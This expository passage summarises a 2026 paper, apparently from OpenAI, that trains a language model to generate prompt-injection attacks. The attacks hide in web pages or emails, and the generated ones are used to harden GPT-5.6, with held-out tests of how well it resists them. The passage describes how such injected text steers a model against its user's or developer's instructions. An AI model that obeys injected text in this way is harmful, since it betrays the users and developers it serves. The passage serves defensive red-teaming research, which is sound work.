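Someone worried about attacks can search for failures instead of estimating how often they happen by chance. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining does. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn that models can quickly overfit to the attacks in limited safety datasets and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. They therefore trained a language model to produce new attacks for OpenAI's safety training.

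Most of their work concerns prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, makes a model act against its user's or developer's instructions. In the usual setup, the attacker can change only one piece of external content or a small set of unprotected files. The attacker gets a reward if the attack succeeds, and the target gets one for resisting it and completing the original task. Checks reject attacks that break the rules, so the attacker can't win by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach.

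Here the attacker and its targets learn at the same time, whereas researchers trained the Go adversary against a frozen victim. When the targets learn to resist one strategy, the attacker has to find another. In early experiments with one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Training it against several different targets produced more varied attacks. OpenAI used about as much computation for this training as for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models.

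OpenAI then used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. To check that the model hadn't just learned to recognise them, the researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some datasets and all programming tasks out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best one. Even a perfect model might not have reached 100%, because the automatic scoring made errors.

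In a simulated attack competition, fewer than 4% of the attacker's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded, a lower rate than for earlier models. However, the same attacker had supplied GPT-5.6's training data. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the original competition in 2025, but they had written those attacks for older models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. Neither result measures how well GPT-5.6 would resist an independently trained attacker with time to study it. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".
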